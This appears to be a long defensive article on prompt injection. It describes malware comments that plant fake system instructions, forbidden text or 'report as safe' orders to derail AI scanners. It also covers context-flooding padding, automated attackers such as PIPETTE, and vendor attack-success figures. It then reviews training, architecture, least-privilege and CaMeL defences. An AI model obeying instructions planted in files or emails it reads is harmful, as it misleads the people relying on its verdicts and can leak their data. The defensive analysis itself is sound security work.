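In June 2026, researchers reported malware that tried to prevent any verdict. It belonged to the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which steal passwords and access keys and spread through npm and PyPI, the public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counts 471 affected package versions across the wider campaign.

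The malicious JavaScript file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that AI safety policies forbid. Comments don't run, so the text didn't affect the malware. But a model asked to inspect the file received the forbidden material along with the code.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) tried one such file on several models. Claude's safety layer blocked the analysis in the chatbot, through the API and in Claude Code. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model running locally read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the disguised code.

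In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to identify the suspicious code as malware before the safety layer replaced its reply with a refusal. The test covered only one file, and companies often adjust their safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to which model to buy today.

In StepSecurity's account of the same campaign, the comment instead told the model to ignore the code and report the package as safe. The attackers changed their packages quickly, so both accounts may be accurate for different samples, and a scanner has to withstand both kinds of comment.

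Ordinary static analysis, which examines a file without running it, still found plenty. Cohen lists three signs that needed no model:

- The package supposedly contained only type definitions, but it ran a script on installation.
- A file at the top level decoded a long disguised string and executed it.
- The package depended on Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no apparent reason.

Socket adds that searching for known patterns and measuring how random the file looks also still work. These methods have gaps too. Some packages in the campaign hid the trigger in compiled code, which a review of the Python source would miss. Another contained only a loader that searched the computer for the malicious file, so a rule that requires both to be in one package would miss it.

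The technique has since spread beyond package repositories. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a decoy request about nuclear weapons. ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. A scanner should report how much of a file it read, because a clean result for the first half doesn't rule out malicious code in the rest.

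### When an exact match is enough

Exact matching is a good defence against a vendor's test string. Anthropic's ended in 64 hexadecimal digits, which allow about 10^77 combinations, so an email would never contain it by accident. An attacker had little room to reword it because its effect depended on those exact characters. The main false alarms would be emails discussing the string, and replacing it with a short notice would leave them readable.

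Media placeholders are nearly as easy to match, because the tokenizer has a fixed list of them. The developer can search for the strings on that list after all decoding, which is useful while waiting for an engine update.

The weapons text has no fixed form, so an attacker can reword it endlessly or choose another forbidden subject, just as they can replace a forged marker with another string that the model has learned to treat as a change of speaker. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be in plain text for the model to read. That is true for a person looking at the file, but a program has to recognise what the text is about, which a list of strings can't do.

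A list can still catch copies. Fetterman found the prime-number comment word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four authors. Attackers evidently reuse text they have seen elsewhere, so adding published examples to the list is worth the small effort.

### What to do when a check stops

Since no list covers every string that can cause a stop, the application has to behave safely after one.

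1. Detect the stop and record it as an event. An application that only counts errors will miss most refusals. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a classifier's refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and that a refused request in a batch counts as "succeeded". In Anthropic's managed agents, a refused turn can even have the ordinary reason for ending, according to Anthropic, so the developer has to check `stop_details` as well. The model may also refuse in plain prose. A scanner can catch that by requiring every verdict in a fixed format and treating anything else as a failure. Crashes and timeouts belong in the same record.

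2. Never count a stop as a pass. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, recommends labelling the item "assessment incomplete". The application should hold that item and continue with the rest of the queue. Automatically condemning it would create a different weakness, because someone could get a rival's harmless package rejected by adding a forbidden comment to it. Cohen rightly treats text designed to manipulate a scanner as suspicious in itself, but a person may still need to find out who put it there.

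3. Remove the offending text before trying again. Repeating the same request usually brings the same refusal, and automatically repeating one that crashed a server could bring down the next server too. If ten emails went into the request and one of them caused a refusal, the application can split them in half and test each half, which finds the culprit in at most four rounds. It should then remove the email from the stored conversation as well, but keep the original for investigation. It shouldn't use this method for crashes on a server that other people are using.

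4. Isolate users and items from one another. The mail assistant can summarise each email in a separate request, so that a stranger's message stops only its own summary. This costs more requests than summarising the inbox in one go. Fetching outside material in a separate process also helps if that process checks the material before passing it on. On a shared server, the operator can give each customer a separate worker, or at least restart failed workers automatically and limit retries.

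5. Fall back to a method without a model. For the mail assistant, this can be a plain list of senders and subject lines, with a note that one message needs attention. A malware scanner can use static analysis, run the file in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) or ask a person. Frichette suggests a similar fallback for any feature that depends on Claude.

Trying another model first is often worthwhile. Anthropic recommends it for most refusals, and Cisco Talos suggests sending refused prompts to a local model. Cohen's results give this some support, since the local Qwen model read a file that Claude's safeguards blocked. But a different text might stop the second model too, so the application still needs a fallback that doesn't read text as instructions. The application should also record the original refusal when the second model succeeds, because otherwise a stranger can test one email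 after another without anybody noticing.

The developer should test all of this before an attack happens. Anthropic's string no longer works for this purpose, but a small test program can stand in for the real API and either return a recorded refusal or a server error, or not reply. The mail assistant passes the test if it still summarizes nine ordinary emails and shows the tenth as unread and unchecked.

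## Training the model and limiting what it may do

A mail assistant that handles refusals and crashes well can still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The model's maker can try to train it not to, and the developer can limit the damage when that training fails. Training has improved a lot since 2024, but nobody has shown that it stops every determined attacker, so the developer shouldn't rely on it to protect anything whose loss would seriously harm the company.

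### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

In 2024, *The Instruction Hierarchy* trained a model to follow the message from the higher-ranking role when messages conflict, but OpenAI couldn't share its training data. The training recipes that outsiders can examine come from other researchers.

StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, is one of the earliest such methods and came out shortly before OpenAI's paper. It has only two ranks, instruction and data. The application puts reserved delimiters around each part, and a filter deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data. The developer fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a fairly small set of examples. Many of these examples have an extra instruction planted in the data, which the correct answer ignores.

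*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) rebuilt this training set from 32,603 tasks that came with data, planting an instruction in half of them. A Llama 2 model trained on it resisted the simplest attack, a request at the end of the data, 99% of the time. When the attacker also put the request at the beginning, resistance fell to 68%. The model had apparently learned where injections usually appear rather than how to recognize them.

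*SecAlign* (2024) adds a wrong answer to each example, so that training also pushes the model away from obeying the injection. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, a revision of the method, give an example like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Provide a recipe for the dish named in the data |
| Data | The word "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga |
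| Preferred answer | An omelette recipe |
| Rejected answer | A history of yoga |

The training then minimises this quantity, called the loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

Here x is the whole input, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. The probability of an answer is π under the model in training and π₀ under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the recipe and less likely to give the history of yoga.

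### A safe model that did no work

SecAlign appeared to provide excellent security, but Chen and colleagues found that it had left a larger model almost unable to use tools. The results are for Llama-3.3-70B and come from the current version of their paper. WASP tests web navigation, and SEP uses short text tasks.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
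| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, automated search | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

A model trained with SecAlign was hard to hijack, but it completed only 6% of its tasks, too few to be useful. SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's own request. For example, when the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

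Meta-SecAlign moves half of the plain injections to the beginning of the data. It also generates both answers with the model it is about to train, because training on another model's answers changes the model's writing style as well as its response to injections. The first change alone raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The improvement over the undefended model is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. For Qwen3.6-27B, a more typical case, training cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2%, and the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

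A model trained to ignore instructions in data may handle emails, which are full of requests, better than an undefended one. When Chen and colleagues asked for a paraphrase of sentences that were themselves commands, the trained model got 78.9% right. The undefended model got only 19.8% right because it tended to carry the commands out.

The attack in the last row of the table still worked nearly half the time. It uses the model's weights to search for a suffix that makes the model comply, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it. The defense also assumes that untrusted text can't break out of its own message, so it needs an encoder that keeps reserved ids out of the email.

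Chen and colleagues also ran the ordinary attacks on commercial models. On AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, where the injection usually asks for something harmless, they succeeded 52.6% and 74.6% of the time. Perhaps these models had learned to reject dangerous requests more reliably than requests from the wrong source. Either way, a low success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a stranger can't change what the mail assistant writes in a summary.

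### Five tokens that nobody can type

Fine-tuning changes the model for every customer, including those who never handle untrusted text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds five tokens to the model's vocabulary and leaves the model otherwise unchanged. Training on examples like StruQ's adjusts only the vectors of these tokens, about 20,000 numbers in all. Developers who need protection put the five tokens at the start of the input, and others leave them out.

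On the largest benchmark, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time with the tokens, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tokens protect against these attacks about as well as fine-tuning does. Attacks found by automated search again succeeded much more often, at 48.8%, down from 95.2% without the tokens.

The tokens are an exact string that helps the defender. Their effect comes from trained vectors that match no ordinary text, so an attacker can't weaken them by finding a clever spelling. But they influence the model without controlling it, and the attacker's text still influences it too. A company with an open model could train its own set in about an hour on four data-centre processors, whereas a customer of a text-only API has to wait for the provider to offer one.

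### Marking every token with its source

In the usual format, a marker at the start of a message is the only sign of who wrote the text after it. Some researchers have changed the model so that every token carries the sign. *Instructional Segment Embedding* adds a second vector to each token's usual one before the model reads it:

input vector = vector of the token + vector of the role

The application supplies the role, so the word "forward" in the stranger's email gets the data vector, whatever the stranger writes around it. Without any training on attacks, adding these vectors cut the success rate from 93% to 60% for an attack that fakes a finished answer and then gives a new instruction. Combined with StruQ's training set, it cut the success rate from 32% to 24% for the strongest attack that put text at both ends of the data.

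*ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens instead. Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees, for example, gives (−1, 3), so the same word has different coordinates as an instruction and as data. Of eight angles tested on Qwen3-8B, from 22.5 to 180 degrees, 90 separated instructions from data best, but scored only 71.4%. The company running the application decides which text counts as data. An email host, for example, would label all emails as data.

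*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single stream with a separate column for each role. At each step, the model reads one row across all the columns and writes the next. Each token can draw on earlier rows in every column. No markers are needed to separate the speakers, because a stranger's text can't leave its column.

Su and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models in this format and in the ordinary one, with no training on attacks. The separate-stream architecture alone reduced the success rate of indirect injections at the end of the data from 76% in one model and 81% in the other to 42% in both. In a game where the attacker tries to extract a password, the success rate barely changed and stayed above 95%.

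The paper says that text in a low-ranking stream "structurally cannot override system-level instructions", but its own 42% result contradicts this. The columns mark where a token came from, but the model still has to use that token to answer, and nothing in the architecture limits it to using the token in proper ways. The security tests had only three streams, for the system, the user and the assistant. The mail assistant would need a separate stream for documents, which appears in the paper only as an illustration.

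Edelman and colleagues point out that neither the role-vector papers nor the stream paper tested forged special tokens. Both included attacks that copy plainer role labels, but their results don't show how a model with role vectors or separate streams would respond to a convincing copy of its own chat format, which is the attack that works best on ordinary models.

### What the vendors reported in 2026

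AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. The figures are hard to compare because the tests, the attackers and the number of attempts all differ:

| Model and date | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
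| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Direct injections | Rate per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Indirect injections | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn | Harmless but unrelated actions | Up to 320 per scenario | 34% of scenarios |

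The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card, and the Fable 5 figures come from an analysis by the agency Digital Applied (2026). The Gemini result comes from research by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, not from a system card.

The first four rows all test Opus 4.6, but its results range from 0% to 78.6% depending on where it works. If attempts on the graphical interface were independent, a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure was lower even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. A few tasks can therefore fail almost every time without this being visible in a vendor's average.

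The word "rate" is also ambiguous. Fable 5's 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, which would be an excellent result. It could instead be the share of single attempts that succeeded, in which case an attacker with 200 attempts could succeed in as many as 56% of scenarios. A buyer should ask which it is. The older Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on the same measure, so Fable 5 is a clear improvement. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, released with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan.

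For GPT-5.6, the attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded slightly less often against two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 (3.32% and 2.94%) than against Sol. On Sol, indirect injections worked about 75 times as often as direct ones. An injection in a stranger's email is indirect, so a headline about the 0.05% rate for direct injections would mislead the mail assistant's developer.

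Even an attack success rate of zero needs careful interpretation. In a note on alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, 200 failed attacks in one coding environment do not establish that a model will resist attacks in other settings.

### When a bigger pile of attacks teaches less

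Companies increasingly train models on attacks that another model has found. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that more successful attacks don't necessarily make better training material. In November, the security press reported the result as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks.

They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks. They kept every attack that worked and trained a copy of the target on each tool's collection, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on correct actions. Then they tried three new kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo tasks and recorded the worst result:

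| Model and training | RL-Hammer: attacks collected | Tasks hijacked afterwards | PISmith: attacks collected | Tasks hijacked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 | 6 of 40 | 7,132 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 1,783 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 | 6 of 40 | 1,783 | 8 of 40 |

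Training on the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and PISmith's collection for Llama was barely larger than the one it was compared with. Most of the evidence for the claim is in the first row. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the untrained Qwen model. The study also compares two collections with each other, so it doesn't show that training on attacks is worse than not training at all.

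An attacking model earns a reward for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as announcing that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat it. Both tools are designed to force variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacking model satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues' own attacker, PIPETTE, has to find new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the system reduces these descriptions to a list of basic techniques. Each new attack then gets a score E from 0 to 1 for how fully the known techniques explain it, and the attacker earns an extra reward:

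reward for novelty = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 otherwise, so gibberish earns nothing. A reworded copy of an old trick earns almost nothing.

Agents were trained on the resulting attacks with a defensive method that also rewards finishing the user's task. Attackers who kept revising their text then succeeded against these agents on 0 to 10% of the 40 tasks. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before the training, but fine-tuning Llama on the other two collections had cut the share of tasks it completed from 40% to about 16%. A vendor that advertises training on thousands of attacks should therefore be able to say how many different techniques those attacks contain.

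### The inherently confusable deputy

All of these methods make an attack less likely to work, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that such improvements will ever fix the problem. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, set out the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

The argument starts from a contrast with SQL injection. Unlike a database, a language model can't keep instructions and data apart. Training, labels and detectors are attempts to add that separation.

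David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy. In the classic case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. A user told it to save its output there under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it carried out the user's request with its own permissions.

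Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but no known fix removes the confusion from a language model, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The organisation should therefore assume the model will sometimes be confused, reduce the harm this can cause, and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk. If it can't, a language model may be the wrong tool.

Some people expect training or architecture to close the gap, and they have reasonable grounds. The NCSC's argument describes current models, and Su and colleagues regard the single stream as inherited from early chatbots rather than necessary. Role vectors and separate columns give the model a distinction that an attacker can't reproduce by typing. Recent models also resist far more attacks than their predecessors. Edelman and colleagues concede that training on forged messages may entirely solve the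 kind of role spoofing they studied, but they expect such a fix to be brittle because training on one kind of cue helped little with another.

This reply is strongest on forged markers, because the question of who wrote a piece of text has a right answer that a network can in principle always find. It is weaker on the rest of the problem. Even a model that correctly identifies a paragraph as a stranger's must still determine how much it should affect the summary, the draft reply and the choice of file. Lowering the failure rate doesn't create a security boundary when an attacker can send another email for free. For anyone deploying an assistant in 2026, the NCSC has the better argument.

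### Giving the assistant less to misuse

Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. When a model has tools, David C suggests planning as if an attacker could use them directly. The mail assistant's developer would ask what happens if the stranger can search the inbox, open company files and send mail as the employee.

David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The company wouldn't let a stranger search its files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while the stranger's email is in its prompt. Ordinary code has to enforce this, because a model that has just followed an injected instruction can't be relied on to limit its own permissions.

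Applied literally, the rule lets an assistant do little after it opens its first outside email. The developer can loosen this limit by splitting the work into tasks and giving each one only the access it needs. For example, a task that summarizes mail doesn't need access to files or the send function, and one that finds a contract needs files but no outside mail. The assistant can also save replies as drafts, or send them freely only to colleagues. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a good guide to what to separate. It consists of private data, untrusted text, and a way to send information out, and an attacker needs all three to steal data.

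Some actions are both useful and dangerous, and for these a person can give approval. The details decide whether this protects anything:

- Ordinary code should show the real recipient, the full text and the attachments. A description written by the model may repeat the attacker's story.
- The approval should come from a button outside the conversation. A model can mistake text for the user's words, including its own, so a "yes" inside the prompt proves nothing.
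- The application should ask only about actions that are hard to undo. An employee who has to approve forty harmless replies a day will soon approve the forty-first without reading it.

Logs help as well, because failed tool calls can reveal an attacker's early attempts, as David C notes.

### Following an email through CaMeL

Least privilege limits which tools the assistant has. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that also controls what data the assistant may pass to those tools. CaMeL fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text, then tracks where each piece of data came from.

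Suppose the employee writes, "Answer the invoice question that came in after lunch and attach the document the sender needs." As before, the stranger's email asks for the latest bank statement. In simplified form, this is what happens:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
mail  = find_mail("invoice question", after="13:00")
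name  = read(mail, "Which document does the sender need?")
doc   = find_file(name)
reply = read(mail, "Draft a short answer")
send_mail(to=mail.sender, body=reply, attach=doc)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It attaches a label to the email that records its source and who may see it. These labels are called capabilities.

3. The `read` function passes the email to a second model, which has no tools. The stranger's paragraph may fool this model completely. It returns "latest bank statement", and the interpreter labels that answer as coming from the stranger.

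4. The interpreter finds the file. Its label allows only the finance staff to see it.

5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that the developer has written. Here the policy allows a file to go to an outsider only if the file's label permits it or the employee named the file. Neither is true, so the interpreter stops and asks the employee.

Steps 1 and 3 resemble a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. They keep the stranger from adding a step to the plan, but they wouldn't have been enough here. The plan already included sending a document to the sender, so the stranger only had to choose the document, and the labels and the policy catch that choice.

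This protection works the same way whether the email contains a forged marker, invisible characters or plain English. Even if the second model mistakes the stranger's text for the employee's, it can only return a value, which the interpreter still treats as the stranger's.

If the user asked only what had come in since lunch, the program would fetch the mail, summarise it and show the result. It would contain no step that opens a file or sends anything, so it could not carry out the request for a bank statement.

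### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a company whose assistant can reach its bank statements, though users may disagree when a task fails that would have worked without CaMeL.

Some of the lost tasks are hard to recover. If the employee writes, "Do what my manager asks in this morning's email", the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see. A developer could let trusted senders' mail reach the planning model, but then anyone who takes over the manager's account can control the plan.

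The *DefensiveTokens* paper notes that system-level defences stop only the prompt injections that manipulate the system's control flow. CaMeL's labels stop somewhat more, but they don't protect what the second model writes. A stranger can still make the summary describe a fake invoice as urgent or leave out a warning from another supplier, and the employee may act on it. The system can also fail if the employee pastes a hostile email into the request itself, because the planner treats whatever the employee types as trusted.

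A program's behaviour can also leak information. If a program visits an outside web page once for each unread message from the bank, whoever runs that page can count the messages by counting the visits, even though the interpreter permits every visit.

The policies are the main practical difficulty, because somebody has to decide who may see each kind of file and keep those decisions up to date. If the rules are too loose, the interpreter allows the bank statement to be sent. If they are too strict, employees face constant questions and start clicking through them.

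The developer of a small assistant can avoid much of this work. If employees only want summaries, the developer can write the plan by hand as code that fetches the mail, has a model without tools summarise each message, and displays the text without loading links or images. This leaves no planning model for an attacker to mislead and no general policy language to maintain. If employees later need to send replies, the developer can add a function for that with its own rules.
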